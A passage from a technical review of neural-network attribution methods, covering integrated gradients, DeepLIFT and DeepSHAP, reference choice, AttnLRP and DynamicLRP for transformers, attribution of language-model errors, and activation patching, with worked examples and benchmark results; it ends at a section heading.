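### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients also measures contributions from a reference, but it uses ordinary derivatives. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the contribution of feature i as

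(xᵢ − xᵢ⁰) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x⁰ + t(x − x⁰))/∂xᵢ dt.

The integral averages the derivative along the straight line from the reference x⁰ to the input x. The contributions add up to f(x) − f(x⁰). Software approximates the integral with derivatives at points on the line.

For the small network, the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1) passes through the points (2t, t). Unit 1 is on throughout, unit 3 is never on, and unit 2 switches on at t = 1/3. The derivatives are 4 and −2 before that point and 3 and −3 after it, so they average 3.33 and −2.67 along the line. Multiplying these averages by the feature differences of 2 and 1 gives contributions of 6.67 and −2.67, exactly the same as those from the Rescale rule.

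The two methods always agree in a network with one hidden layer and a linear output. Each hidden pre-activation changes at a constant rate along the line, so the unit's average slope equals the Rescale multiplier, which is the unit's total change in activation divided by its total change in pre-activation.

The methods can disagree when the network has a second hidden layer. Units in that layer receive the outputs of a nonlinear function, so their pre-activations no longer change at a constant rate. The derivatives are also products of slopes from different layers, and the average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages.

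Sundararajan and colleagues show this with two networks that give the same output for every input:

- Network A: max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂))
- Network B: max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂))

Both networks output 1 for the input (3, 1). With (0, 0) as the reference, integrated gradients gives contributions of 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks, while the Rescale rule gives 1.5 and −0.5 for network A but 2 and −1 for network B. In network B, the unit that computes max(0, x₁ − 1) is on for the last two thirds of the line from the reference to the input, but the output unit is on only for the last half, so the derivative with respect to x₁ is 1 for half of the line. DeepLIFT compares only the endpoints and multiplies 2/3 by 1 to get a multiplier of 2/3 for x₁.

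Sundararajan and colleagues call the missing property implementation invariance. They consider its absence a serious flaw because training could arrive at either network. The objection is convincing if the scores are meant to explain the prediction itself, but less so for someone studying how a particular network computes its output, since A and B compute it differently.

The theoretical case for integrated gradients rests on Friedman's result on dividing costs in economics. He showed that methods that integrate derivatives along a path are the only ones that always satisfy four conditions: implementation invariance, completeness, linearity, and a score of zero for any feature that doesn't affect the function's output. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features equally.

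These conditions do not settle every disagreement. When the output is the smaller of two features, integrated gradients and the Rescale rule give that feature all the credit, while Shapley values split the credit evenly. Shrikumar and colleagues call the one-sided result misleading, but Sundararajan and colleagues think that preferring either result is somewhat subjective. The even split reflects that both features must rise from zero to raise the output, while the one-sided split reflects which feature limited the output as they rose.

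### Averaging over many references with DeepSHAP

A single reference can be unrepresentative, so DeepSHAP, a method from the SHAP family, computes DeepLIFT contributions against many references and averages them. The averaged contributions add up to the network's output for the input minus its average output for the references. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) includes DeepSHAP among the methods that fill in absent features from a background dataset.

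With just the references (0, 0) and (1, 1), the small network's averaged contributions are 4.83 and −1.33. They add up to 3.5, which is 6 minus the average reference output of 2.5. Using the average input (0.5, 0.5) as a single reference instead gives a reference output of 3 and contributions of 4.5 and −1.5. *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025) takes this second approach, using DeepLIFT with the dataset average as the reference to approximate Shapley values.

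Averaging contributions over several references avoids comparing the input with an average input that may not resemble any real case. But it can hide differences between the contributions. If a linear model has a weight of 1, a feature with a value of 5 contributes 5 compared with a reference of 0 and −5 compared with a reference of 10. The average is zero, even though the feature contributes in both comparisons.

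### Tests on digits and simulated DNA

Shrikumar and colleagues first tested DeepLIFT on MNIST, with a convolutional network that classified 99.2 percent of the test digits correctly. The task was to turn one digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3 or a 6, by erasing pixels. They ranked pixels by the difference between each pixel's scores for the original and target classes, then erased up to 157 of them, or 20 percent of the image. They measured success by how far the log-odds moved towards the target class, over 1,000 images.

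DeepLIFT with RevealCancel did better than the other backward methods, including integrated gradients, gradient × input and guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals at ReLU units. DeepLIFT did worse with the Rescale rule. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient × input, which suggests that saturation is uncommon on this dataset. So DeepLIFT's advantage here probably comes from separating positive and negative changes rather than from solving the saturation problem.

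The second test used simulated DNA, for which the correct evidence was known. Shrikumar and colleagues generated random sequences of 200 letters and inserted up to three copies each of two motifs, the short patterns that the proteins GATA1 and TAL1 bind to. A quarter of the sequences had both kinds of motif, a quarter only GATA1, a quarter only TAL1, and a quarter neither. One network learned three tasks: detecting GATA1 motifs, TAL1 motifs, and sequences with both. At every position, the reference input had the expected frequencies of A, C, G and T (0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3) instead of a single letter.

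A good method should give TAL1 motifs high scores in the TAL1 task and low scores in the GATA1 task. In the task that requires both, each motif should score higher when the other is present. Guided backpropagation multiplied by the input credited TAL1 motifs in the GATA1 task and did not capture the cooperation between the two motifs. Gradient × input gave some weak matches very high scores because its scores jumped at a threshold. In the task that requires both motifs, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with only the Rescale rule sometimes gave clear TAL1 motifs a score of zero or less, but RevealCancel did not.

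The best version used RevealCancel in the fully connected layer and the Rescale rule in the convolutional layers, which reduced noise. But on MNIST, adding the Rescale rule made the results worse. The experiments support separating positive and negative changes, but they do not show in which layers of a new network to do so.

The simulation also shows what determines the label, which may not be what the network uses. *inMOTIFin* (2025) checks a classifier for the same two kinds of motif more directly, by comparing the classifier's outputs for 1,000 background sequences before and after inserting one or both motifs. The differences measure the network's response without using a propagation rule.

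### Sensitivity-n

The test by Ancona and colleagues that sets random groups of features to zero is based on a property they call Sensitivity-n. A method has this property if, for every group of n features, the contributions of the group add up to the change in output when all of them are removed:

Σ Rᵢ = f(x) − f(x with the n features set to zero).

When n is the total number of features, this is completeness with a reference of zero. In the small network, the DeepLIFT contributions of 6.67 and −2.67 sum to 4, the change when both features are removed, but they differ from the changes of 5 and −3 when each is removed alone.

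Ancona and colleagues measured the correlation between the two sides of this equation for groups of up to about 80 percent of the features. They tested digit classifiers with two architectures and four activation functions, a classifier for small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), Inception V3, and two networks that classified film reviews as positive or negative. DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule and integrated gradients correlated very highly with each other in most cases, which supports using DeepLIFT as a fast approximation of integrated gradients. In the simpler of the two review networks, all the methods gave the same scores, and the correlation was close to its maximum for almost every group size. That network was nearly linear, and each word had about the same effect on the output regardless of context.

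The number of pixels removed can change which method looks better. For one image of a zero, ranking pixels by the effect of removing each one alone identified pixels whose removal changed the output faster at first. After about 20 pixels, removing those ranked highest by integrated gradients had the larger effect. Several pixels in the empty centre may matter together even if removing any one of them makes little difference.

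This test removes features by setting them to zero, which is also the reference for DeepLIFT and integrated gradients. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) compared more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet-50 with over 2,000 images, removing the highest-ranked pixels first. The value that replaced those pixels changed the ranking of the methods and could determine which one performed best.

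The same problem occurs in a linear model. Setting a feature to zero changes the output by the feature's weight times its value, so gradient × input gives the best order for removing features. Adding noise between 0 and 1 changes the output by half the weight on average, so the plain gradient gives the best order. Picard and colleagues also found that no standard way of replacing pixels both removed their information and kept the image similar to the training data. A high Sensitivity-n score is therefore evidence that a method predicts the effect of setting features to zero, but not the effect of replacing them with other reference values.

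### When activations multiply

The Rescale rule covers functions of one pre-activation. Some networks, such as LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), also multiply two activations, so that a value between 0 and 1 controls how much of another value passes through. Ancona and colleagues use the function max(0, x₁ − 1) · max(0, x₂) to show that DeepLIFT can lose completeness when activations are multiplied.

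For the input (2, 1), both factors are 1 and the output is 1. For the reference (0, 0), the output is 0. The first factor has a multiplier of ½ and the second has a multiplier of 1. At the multiplication, the calculation uses the ordinary derivative, which for each factor is the value of the other factor. The contributions are therefore 2·½·1 = 1 and 1·1·1 = 1. Each feature gets credit for the entire product, so the contributions add up to 2 even though the output differs from the reference output by only 1.

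Integrated gradients gives 0.75 and 0.25, which add up to 1, because it follows both factors as they grow. In the LSTM network that classified film reviews, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients no longer agreed, and Ancona and colleagues advise against this form of DeepLIFT there. A separate rule that divides the change in a product between its factors can restore the total, so the problem is not inherent in comparing an input with a reference.

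### Choosing a reference

Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to choose a reference based on what they want to measure differences against. For DNA, they suggest using letter frequencies as the reference, or shuffling the original sequence several times and averaging the results. Shuffling keeps the letters but breaks up the motifs, so the scores indicate what the order of the letters contributes.

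Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference that produces an output near zero and contains no signal, such as a black image. They add the second condition because an adversarial example can also produce an output near zero, and its hidden pattern would affect the scores. *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) rejects the requirement that the output be near zero. A network that locates objects outputs coordinates, which need not be near zero for a black image. The paper allows any reference, as long as users interpret the scores as explaining the difference from it. This fits the definition better, since completeness holds for any reference output.

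A feature whose value equals its reference value always gets a contribution of zero, so with a black reference image, the black pixels of a black cat get no credit. Ancona and colleagues point out that zero can mean either a missing feature or an observed value of zero. Sarpong and Commey add that the straight line from an all-zero reference to the input can pass through inputs unlike any in the training data. The network's behaviour there still affects the scores. Using a blurred copy of the image as the reference can keep the path closer to realistic inputs.

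The choice of reference affects the measured quality of the attributions. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) evaluates integrated gradients on 500 photographs with DiffID, a quality score for which higher is better. Integrated gradients scored 0.156 with a black reference, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. The paper's own method, which takes a different path from the reference to the image, scored between 0.314 and 0.345 with all three. Some of the sensitivity to the reference therefore comes from the straight path that integrated gradients takes.

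The effect of the reference also depends on the part of the network. In *LIG*, Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026) applied integrated gradients within each layer of BERT-base, a language model, on 1,700 sentences. They calculated contributions separately for a layer's two parts, combined them, and checked whether the result matched the contributions for the whole layer. Changing the reference for the feed-forward part altered the mismatch by only about 0.001. The reference for the attention part, which combines information from different words, mattered more. This tests consistency, so it doesn't show which reference gives the correct contributions.

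The choice of reference determines which question the contributions answer, as an example from climate science shows. Higgs and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Mamalakis and colleagues, whose network estimated the global average temperature from a map of temperatures. For the year 2022, with a reference of 0°C, the contributions explained why the network predicted 15.4°C instead of 0°C, and the tropics and subtropics contributed most. With the average map for 1850–1880 as the reference, the contributions explained why 2022 was warmer than the pre-industrial period, and they highlighted land and mid-latitude oceans. With a map for 2025, they explained why 2022 was cooler by 0.3°C, and all of them were small. Integrated gradients and DeepSHAP gave almost identical results when they used the same reference, so the reference mattered more than the method.

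When no single reference is obvious, users can average over several. DeepSHAP does this for DeepLIFT, and Expected Gradients, described in *FRInGe* (2026), does it for integrated gradients. Users can also report the results for each reference separately. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) does this for brain recordings, using a flat signal and random noise with the same mean and variance as the training data. The flat signal represents no activity, while the noise keeps these statistics but removes the patterns over time.

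*Deep Learning and Explainable AI* (2025), a review of genetics research, finds no agreed guideline for choosing a reference. A universal guideline seems unlikely, because the right choice depends on what the user wants to know. A rejected loan applicant may want a comparison with approved applicants, while an auditor may want one with everyone who applied.

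## AttnLRP: propagation rules for language models

The methods so far mostly explain networks that add up activations using fixed weights. Transformers, which current language models are built on, also multiply activations by one another and divide them by a number computed from a whole group of activations. The basic and epsilon rules of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) do not cover these operations. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) proposed rules that treat some of the activations as constants. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) developed rules that also propagate scores through most of the activations that the earlier rules treat as constants.

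### The operations inside a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers. It then computes a logit for every token that could come next. LRP starts from one of these logits and works backward to give each number in the input lists a score. An input token's contribution is the sum of the scores for its list.

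Attention layers carry information from one token to another. For every token, the layer computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. It multiplies the current token's query by another token's key, number by number, and adds up the products to get a match score. Softmax turns the match scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to one. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its attention weight:

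output = A₁V₁ + A₂V₂ + …

Achtibat and colleagues object to treating attention weights as an explanation, as some researchers do, because the weights are the same no matter which output token one wants to explain and don't account for the rest of the network. That includes the feed-forward layers, which lie between the attention layers and appear to store much of a language model's factual knowledge.

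Normalisation and gating also cause difficulties. Normalisation rescales a token's list of activations to a standard size. Gating, which some feed-forward layers use, multiplies one activation by another to control its strength.

### Splitting a product

For the product 2·3 = 6, the derivative with respect to the first factor is 3, so gradient × input gives that factor a score of 2·3 = 6. The second factor also gets 6, so the scores add up to 12 instead of 6. The same double counting made DeepLIFT lose completeness when activations multiply. The error can grow quickly with depth, since squaring a number ten times in a row multiplies the total score by 1,024. Achtibat and colleagues prove that the epsilon rule also doubles the total if it assigns scores to both the attention weights and the values.

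AttnLRP splits a product's score equally between its factors, so if a product of two factors has a score of 6, each factor gets 3. In an attention layer, it first divides the output's score among the terms AᵢVᵢ in proportion to their size, then gives half of each term's share to the attention weight Aᵢ and half to the value Vᵢ.

The equal split matches the Shapley values when an absent factor counts as zero, because the product is then zero unless both factors are present. If an absent factor counts as 1 instead, the product of 2 and 3 rises from 1 to 6, and the Shapley values are no longer equal but 2 and 3.

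The split also depends on the order of multiplication. In 2·3·4 = 24, multiplying 2 and 3 first gives scores of 6, 6 and 12, while multiplying 3 and 4 first gives 12, 6 and 6. Two programs that compute the same product can therefore produce different explanations. Sundararajan and colleagues criticised DeepLIFT for this lack of implementation invariance.

### Normalisation

Root-mean-square normalisation divides each activation in a list by the square root of the average of their squares. For the activations 1 and 7, the average of the squares is 25, so the layer divides both by 5 and outputs 0.2 and 1.4.

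Doubling both activations leaves the outputs unchanged because the divisor doubles too. The gradient × input scores for an output add up to the rate at which it changes as both activations are scaled together, so here they must add up to zero. For the output of 1.4, the scores are −0.028 and 0.028, which gives the second activation almost no credit even though it clearly produced this output.

In practice, the layer adds a tiny constant ε before taking the square root, to avoid dividing by zero. Ali and colleagues analysed LayerNorm, a similar operation that first subtracts the average, and showed that the fraction of the total score that remains is ε divided by the sum of ε and the variance of the activations. With a variance of 1 and a typical ε of 0.000001, about a millionth of the score remains.

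Their solution is to treat the divisor as a constant. Dividing by 5 is then a linear operation, so the whole 1.4 goes to the second activation and the whole 0.2 to the first. AttnLRP uses the same rule.

The rule restores the total but ignores how each activation affects the other outputs through the divisor. For example, raising the second activation from 7 to 8 increases the divisor to 5.7 and lowers the first output from 0.2 to 0.175, yet the rule gives the second activation no share of that output.

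Achtibat and colleagues derive the normalisation rule from deep Taylor decomposition by choosing zero as the reference point. For softmax, they choose the actual input instead. These choices are practical, since using the actual input for normalisation would lose almost the entire score, but they illustrate Sixt and Landgraf's objection that the theory does not specify which reference point to use.

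### Two ways to handle softmax

Ali and colleagues also treat the attention weights as constants. This makes an attention layer a linear layer whose weights vary with the input, so the entire score goes to the values. AttnLRP instead gives half of the score to the attention weights and propagates that half through softmax to the match scores, then to the queries and keys.

Consider two tokens with match scores of 1.10 and 0. Softmax turns these into attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If the values are 4 and 8, the output is 0.75·4 + 0.25·8 = 5, which the methods divide as follows:

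| Method | First value | Second value | First match score | Second match score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 3 | 2 | −0.82 | 0 | 4.18 |
| Ali and colleagues | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| AttnLRP | 1.5 | 1 | −0.41 | 0 | 2.09 |

The first match score has a negative contribution because it draws attention away from the larger value. If it were 0, the two attention weights would be equal and the output would be 6 instead of 5. Ali and colleagues' rule misses this effect. It gives a token no credit for directing attention to other tokens, and it produces no scores for queries and keys. AttnLRP assigns the first match score a contribution of −0.41, which has the right sign but is smaller in magnitude than the actual change of −1.

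AttnLRP pays for this by giving up strict conservation. Its softmax rule is

Rᵢ = xᵢ · (Rᵢ′ − sᵢ · Σⱼ Rⱼ′),

where xᵢ is a match score, sᵢ is the attention weight that softmax computes from it, and Rᵢ′ is the score of that attention weight. In the example, the attention weights have scores of 1.5 and 1. Only −0.41 of this 2.5 reaches the match scores, and a bias term absorbs the other 2.91.

Achtibat and colleagues justify the bias term by noting that softmax does not output zero when its inputs are zero. For example, two match scores of 0 give two attention weights of 0.5. Part of each weight therefore does not depend on the match scores, much like the bias of an ordinary unit.

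Earlier versions of LRP for transformers preserved the total by spreading this bias over the match scores or by giving each match score the full score of its attention weight. Both approaches can give a nonzero score to a match score of 0. The epsilon rule then divides that nonzero score by 0 plus a tiny constant, which produces an extremely large value. Achtibat and colleagues demonstrated this with Meta's language model LLaMA 2 as it answered a question about a Wikipedia article on Mount Everest. With AttnLRP or Ali and colleagues' rules, the scores stayed between −4 and 4. With the other two approaches, they ranged from about −10¹⁵ to 10¹⁵, and the heatmaps looked like random noise.

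Softmax can also saturate when one attention weight is close to 1, so that almost no score passes through it. The values still receive their half of the score, so this problem is less serious inside attention than for a softmax at the network's output. Achtibat and colleagues avoid the output softmax by explaining logits.

### Gating and activation functions

If a gate with an activation of 0.5 multiplies another activation of 4, the product is 2. AttnLRP splits this equally, assigning 1 to each activation. Ali and colleagues' older method did not cover gating, so Achtibat and colleagues extended it for comparison by treating the gate as a constant, which assigns the whole 2 to the other activation.

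For an activation function with one input and one output, AttnLRP passes the score on unchanged. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations of LRP for transformers, including Ali and colleagues', left out this step and used LRP rules only inside the attention blocks.

Passing the score on unchanged amounts to using the ratio of activation to pre-activation. This ratio caused enormous scores for sigmoid units, but it is safer here because GELU and SiLU, the usual functions in these models, output zero for an input of zero, and their ratio always lies between 0 and 1.

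### What the constant-attention rules achieved

Ali and colleagues' rules are easy to implement. The user marks the attention weights and normalisation divisors as constants in the program, then computes gradient × input as usual. On a sentiment classifier and a classifier of handwritten digits, the contributions added up to nearly the network's output. The total from plain gradient × input didn't match the output, and for the digits it tended to fall as the output rose.

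To test faithfulness, they started with a text made up only of "unknown" tokens and restored the original tokens from the highest score to the lowest. A good ranking should quickly raise the probability of the correct class. They measured the area under this probability curve on nine datasets, two of which consisted of graphs rather than text. For two collections of film reviews, the results were:

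| Rules | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.847 | 0.920 |
| Constant attention weights only | 0.855 | 0.911 |
| Constant normalisation divisor only | 0.907 | 0.935 |
| Both | 0.908 | 0.939 |

The combination did best on all nine datasets, but most of the gain came from the normalisation rule. Treating the attention weights as constants added little, and on its own it did slightly worse than gradient × input on IMDB. This fits the arithmetic above, where normalisation removes nearly the whole score while attention only distorts it.

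Ali and colleagues also used the contributions to look for bias in DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They found no consistent difference between male and female names. The names "lee", "barry" and "coen" were among those that pushed predictions most strongly towards positive sentiment, while "saddam hussein", "castro" and "chan" pushed them towards negative. The contributions identify names worth investigating. Swapping the names in otherwise identical sentences would test the effect directly, but Ali and colleagues wanted to avoid artificial sentences that differ from the training data.

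### The 2024 tests of AttnLRP

Achtibat and colleagues measured faithfulness by deleting inputs in two orders, from most to least relevant and the reverse. If the explanation is good, the logit falls quickly in the first case and slowly in the second. The faithfulness score is the area between the two logit curves, so a random ranking scores about zero. For the 7-billion-parameter language model LLaMA 2, they deleted a token by setting its embedding to zero. They used 4,000 samples each from IMDB and Wikipedia, and 3,200 ImageNet photographs for ViT-B-16, a transformer that classifies images.

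The AttnLRP paper also reports tests of two models on SQuAD v2, a collection of questions about short texts. Mixtral 8x7b contains several alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that sets how much each contributes. Flan-T5-XL has no experts or router. The measure here was how often the token with the highest score lay within the correct answer.

| Method | ViT-B-16, ImageNet | LLaMA 2, IMDB | LLaMA 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, SQuAD v2 | Flan-T5-XL, SQuAD v2 |
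|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| AtMan | 0.70 | −0.20 | 3.31 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Gradient-weighted attention rollout | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Ali and colleagues | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

AtMan suppresses one token at a time inside the attention layers and measures the effect. Gradient-weighted attention rollout combines the attention weights of successive layers, using gradients to make them specific to one output. Kernel SHAP scored 4.71 on the images but required too much computation to run on the large language models. Achtibat and colleagues also tried SmoothGrad, unweighted attention rollout and a version of Grad-CAM, none of which matched AttnLRP in any column.

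The treatment of softmax contributes little to the image result. AttnLRP used the gamma rule for ViT-B-16 to reduce noise. Ali and colleagues' method scored 2.53 with the epsilon rule but 6.06 with the gamma rule, almost the same as AttnLRP. Achtibat and colleagues therefore suggest skipping softmax in image transformers when speed matters.

The new rules made a larger difference in language models. Achtibat and colleagues started with the older rules and replaced them one operation at a time. On Wikipedia, the new attention rules raised LLaMA 2's score from 7.85 to 9.49, and the gating rule raised it to 10.93. Mixtral's accuracy rose from 0.50 to 0.70 with the attention rules, which was less than half of its total improvement, then to 0.78 with the gating rule and 0.96 with the router rule.

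The question-answering test is weaker evidence than the deletion test because it assumes that the model relies only on the passage containing the answer, which Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge is not quite true. Its results also depend on the measure. When they compared all positively scored tokens with the correct answer, AtMan had more overlap than AttnLRP on Mixtral, 0.83 compared with 0.72. The deletion test has the same weakness as the earlier pixel tests, since texts with many zeroed tokens look unlike the training data.

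AttnLRP also scores units inside the network. For the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", the language model Phi-1.5 predicted "Arctic", and one of the most relevant units was active mainly for texts about cold. Achtibat and colleagues switched this unit off and strongly amplified another that responded to sweets. The model then continued the sentence with treats from a candy store. This shows that the second unit can steer the output, but amplifying a unit far beyond its normal range is a poor test of how much the first unit contributed to "Arctic". Activation patching gives a more direct comparison.

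Some influences are hard to assign even with these rules. For example, token order affects attention, and *Revisiting LRP* (2025) describes scores for token positions as the missing ingredient in explanations of transformers.

### DynamicLRP: one rule per operation

AttnLRP's software needs an adapted copy of every model architecture it explains, so someone has to write more code whenever developers rearrange the layers or invent a new kind of layer. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) avoids this with DynamicLRP, which attaches propagation rules to elementary operations such as addition, matrix multiplication and softmax.

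Software for training neural networks already records these operations in a computation graph to calculate derivatives. DynamicLRP follows the same graph backward from the output. At each operation, it uses the rule for that type of operation to divide the score among the inputs. A new architecture needs no new code if it combines operations that already have rules.

The difficulty is that the graph stores only what the derivatives require. The derivative of a + b is 1 for both numbers, so the software does not keep a and b, but LRP needs them to divide the score. DynamicLRP solves this with placeholders called promises:

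1. At an addition, it creates a promise that holds the score to be divided.
2. It continues backward until it finds operations whose stored values allow it to recompute a and b.
3. It recomputes a and b by running the operations in between forward again.
4. It divides the score and applies the postponed rules along the same path.

Transformers need an extra step because their residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, can cause a deadlock in which two branches of the graph wait for each other. DynamicLRP resolves this deadlock by letting promises search ahead in the graph before the scores arrive.

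Lee and Millan Arias implemented rules for 47 operations and checked them against the graphs of 15 models, including language models, image classifiers, the speech recogniser Whisper and Mamba, a language model that does not use attention. The rules covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in these graphs (99.92 percent), but a rule that covers an operation may not divide the score well. For addition, Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing the score among the inputs in proportion to their absolute values. If 5 and −3 add up to 2 and the score to divide is also 2, the inputs get 1.25 and 0.75, so −3 gets a positive score even though it lowered the sum. Bach and colleagues had rejected this kind of proportional division for linear models.

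In a deletion test on ViT-B-16 with 1,000 images, DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46, compared with 0.10 for integrated gradients and about zero for gradient × input. This is some independent evidence for AttnLRP's advantage over gradient methods on images. It does not support the softmax rule, because Lee and Millan Arias skipped softmax and propagated relevance only through the final multiplication in each attention layer. A tie was also likely because they set up DynamicLRP to imitate AttnLRP. On VGG16, an older image classifier without attention, DynamicLRP scored 1.77 and an existing LRP program, Zennit, scored 1.69.

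On SQuAD v2 questions, the highest-scoring token was within the model's own answer 97.5 percent of the time for RoBERTa-large and 98.6 percent for Flan-T5-large. Only the Flan-T5-large scores were computed with the AttnLRP rules. The high figure for RoBERTa-large without them suggests that this test is so easy that it can't distinguish good propagation rules from mediocre ones.

### Explaining why a model chose the wrong token

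Most tests of these methods use short texts or tasks that the model gets right. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied AttnLRP to mistakes that language models make on standard benchmarks. They explained the logit of the wrong token minus the logit of a better alternative. An input token therefore gets a positive score if it favours the wrong token, a negative score if it favours the alternative, and zero if it raises both logits equally.

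To pair a wrong token with a suitable alternative, Tan and colleagues had four language models each propose the token where the answer first went wrong. Human annotators checked the cases where at least two models agreed. Replacing the wrong token with the alternative had to lead to a correct answer. The wrong token's logit also had to exceed the alternative's by more than 1, which makes the wrong token at least 2.7 times as probable.

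| Benchmark | Task | Failures collected | Usable for attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following instructions | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | long tasks for AI agents | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | mathematics | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | programming | 270 | 19.6% |

Only about one failure in five met these conditions, so the findings apply to mistakes that a single token can repair, not to those that build up over many steps.

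In one IFEval case, a user asked for a travel plan in Shakespearean style without commas. Qwen3-0.6B still preferred a comma after "In the land of thy golden halls". The word "commas" in the instruction got no negative score, so it did not count against the comma. In the larger Qwen3-4B, the same word had a clearly negative score. Tan and colleagues call this underweighting a relevant token, and it was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks. They also found that irrelevant tokens sometimes had too much influence, particularly in programming and agent tasks.

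The scores of the input tokens appeared to explain most of the usable failures on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus. When they did not, Tan and colleagues traced the scores from layer to layer in an attribution graph. For example, one model wrote "First" instead of an opening double bracket. The mistake was puzzling because the brackets in the prompt had strongly negative scores. The graph showed that "First" added more to the final position in several later layers and eventually outweighed the brackets.

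This approach failed for many of the mathematical mistakes. Qwen3-0.6B wrote that 1.0175²⁰ is approximately 1.4, then predicted "0" as the next digit, although the correct value begins 1.41. Neither the input scores nor the graph explained this error. The contributions can show that the model used the numbers 1.0175 and 20, but not how it calculated the power. Tan and colleagues suspect that explaining such errors requires scores for individual units, whereas their graphs combine all the units at each position.

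The successful cases also depend on human judgement. Two of the researchers checked whether a heatmap revealed the cause of a failure, and calling a token underweighted requires a judgement about how much weight it should have had. The heatmaps leave out special tokens, such as the one that marks the beginning of the text, which often get disproportionately large scores. Masking the input tokens with the highest scores provides stronger evidence, because it measures the model's response. On average, masking about two tokens was enough to change the wrong prediction to a different token.

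Tan and colleagues then ran larger Qwen3 models on the IFEval examples that the smallest one had failed. The larger models corrected most of the mistakes, and the scores for the instructions, the task and the answer so far all became more negative. Tan and colleagues interpret this as evidence of real improvement rather than reliance on superficial cues. The overall shift comes partly from the method, because the scores divide up the logit difference, which is negative when a mistake is corrected. The change in the instructions' scores is more informative. They were not negative in the smallest model but became clearly negative in the larger ones, which suggests that the larger models made more use of the instructions.

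### Using relevance scores while the model is running

Allouche and Keshet (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, use AttnLRP to change a model's answers as well as explain them. They study multimodal models, which take images or sound as well as text and sometimes describe objects that are not there. They found that text tokens dominated the contributions, and that image or sound tokens tended to have less influence when the model made a mistake.

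LIME (Learning Inference-time Modality Enhancement) is unrelated to the surrogate method of the same name. For each token that the model generates, LIME computes the AttnLRP scores and adjusts the keys and values in the attention layers to increase the share of the score that goes to the image or sound. A penalty keeps the probabilities for the next token close to the original ones. LIME discards the adjustments before the next token and does not change the model's weights. Because AttnLRP already uses derivatives, optimising its scores requires second derivatives.

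Allouche and Keshet tested LIME with POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in a picture. On MSCOCO photographs, LIME raised the average accuracy of the model LLaVA-1.5-7B from 79.8 to 87.9 percent, while the best competing method reached 87.0 percent. The hardest questions ask about absent objects that often occur alongside the ones in the picture. On these, the competing method was slightly more accurate, with 86.3 percent against LIME's 85.5.

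They also counted captions that mentioned at least one nonexistent object:

| Model | Captions with a nonexistent object, before and after | Real objects mentioned, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 52.0% → 42.7% | 75.2% → 72.0% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 46.0% → 44.5% | 64.3% → 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct | 25.6% → 21.2% | 55.1% → 56.5% |

Part of LLaVA-1.5-7B's improvement may come from more cautious captions, since the model also mentioned fewer of the objects that were present. The other two models mentioned more of the objects that were present and fewer nonexistent ones, which caution alone would not explain.

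These results show that raising the scores of image tokens changes the model usefully. They provide less evidence about whether each score is correct, because a rough measure of the image's influence might be enough to push the model in the right direction. Once LIME has optimised the scores, a high score for the image is also no longer independent evidence that the model relied on it. Answer accuracy provides an independent check, because LIME does not optimise it directly.

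## RelP: propagated scores checked against interventions

Relevance propagation scores a model's internal units and layers as well as its inputs. Deleting tokens tests only the input scores, but researchers can test the internal scores by changing activations inside the model. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) judged relevance scores against such interventions. Their method, RelP (relevance patching), estimates how much a language model's output would change if one component had the activation it produces for a different prompt.

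### Activation patching

Activation patching measures this change directly. It needs two prompts that differ in a controlled way. The original prompt might be "Then, Anna and Tom went to the shop. Anna gave a book to", which should continue with "Tom". Swapping the names gives a patch prompt that should continue with "Anna". A suitable measure of the output, L, is the logit of "Tom" minus the logit of "Anna". The procedure has four steps:

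1. Run the model on the patch prompt x′ and store the activations.
2. Run it on the original prompt x and record L.
3. Run it on x again, but overwrite the activation of one component n with the stored one and let the later layers recompute their activations.
4. Subtract the result of step 2 from the result of step 3.

In symbols, the effect of component n is

L(x with n set to n(x′)) − L(x),

averaged over many pairs of prompts. A negative effect means that the component's original activation favoured "Tom". Step 3 takes a separate forward pass for every component, which becomes expensive because a model can have a thousand attention heads and hundreds of thousands of units in its feed-forward layers.

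### Attribution patching

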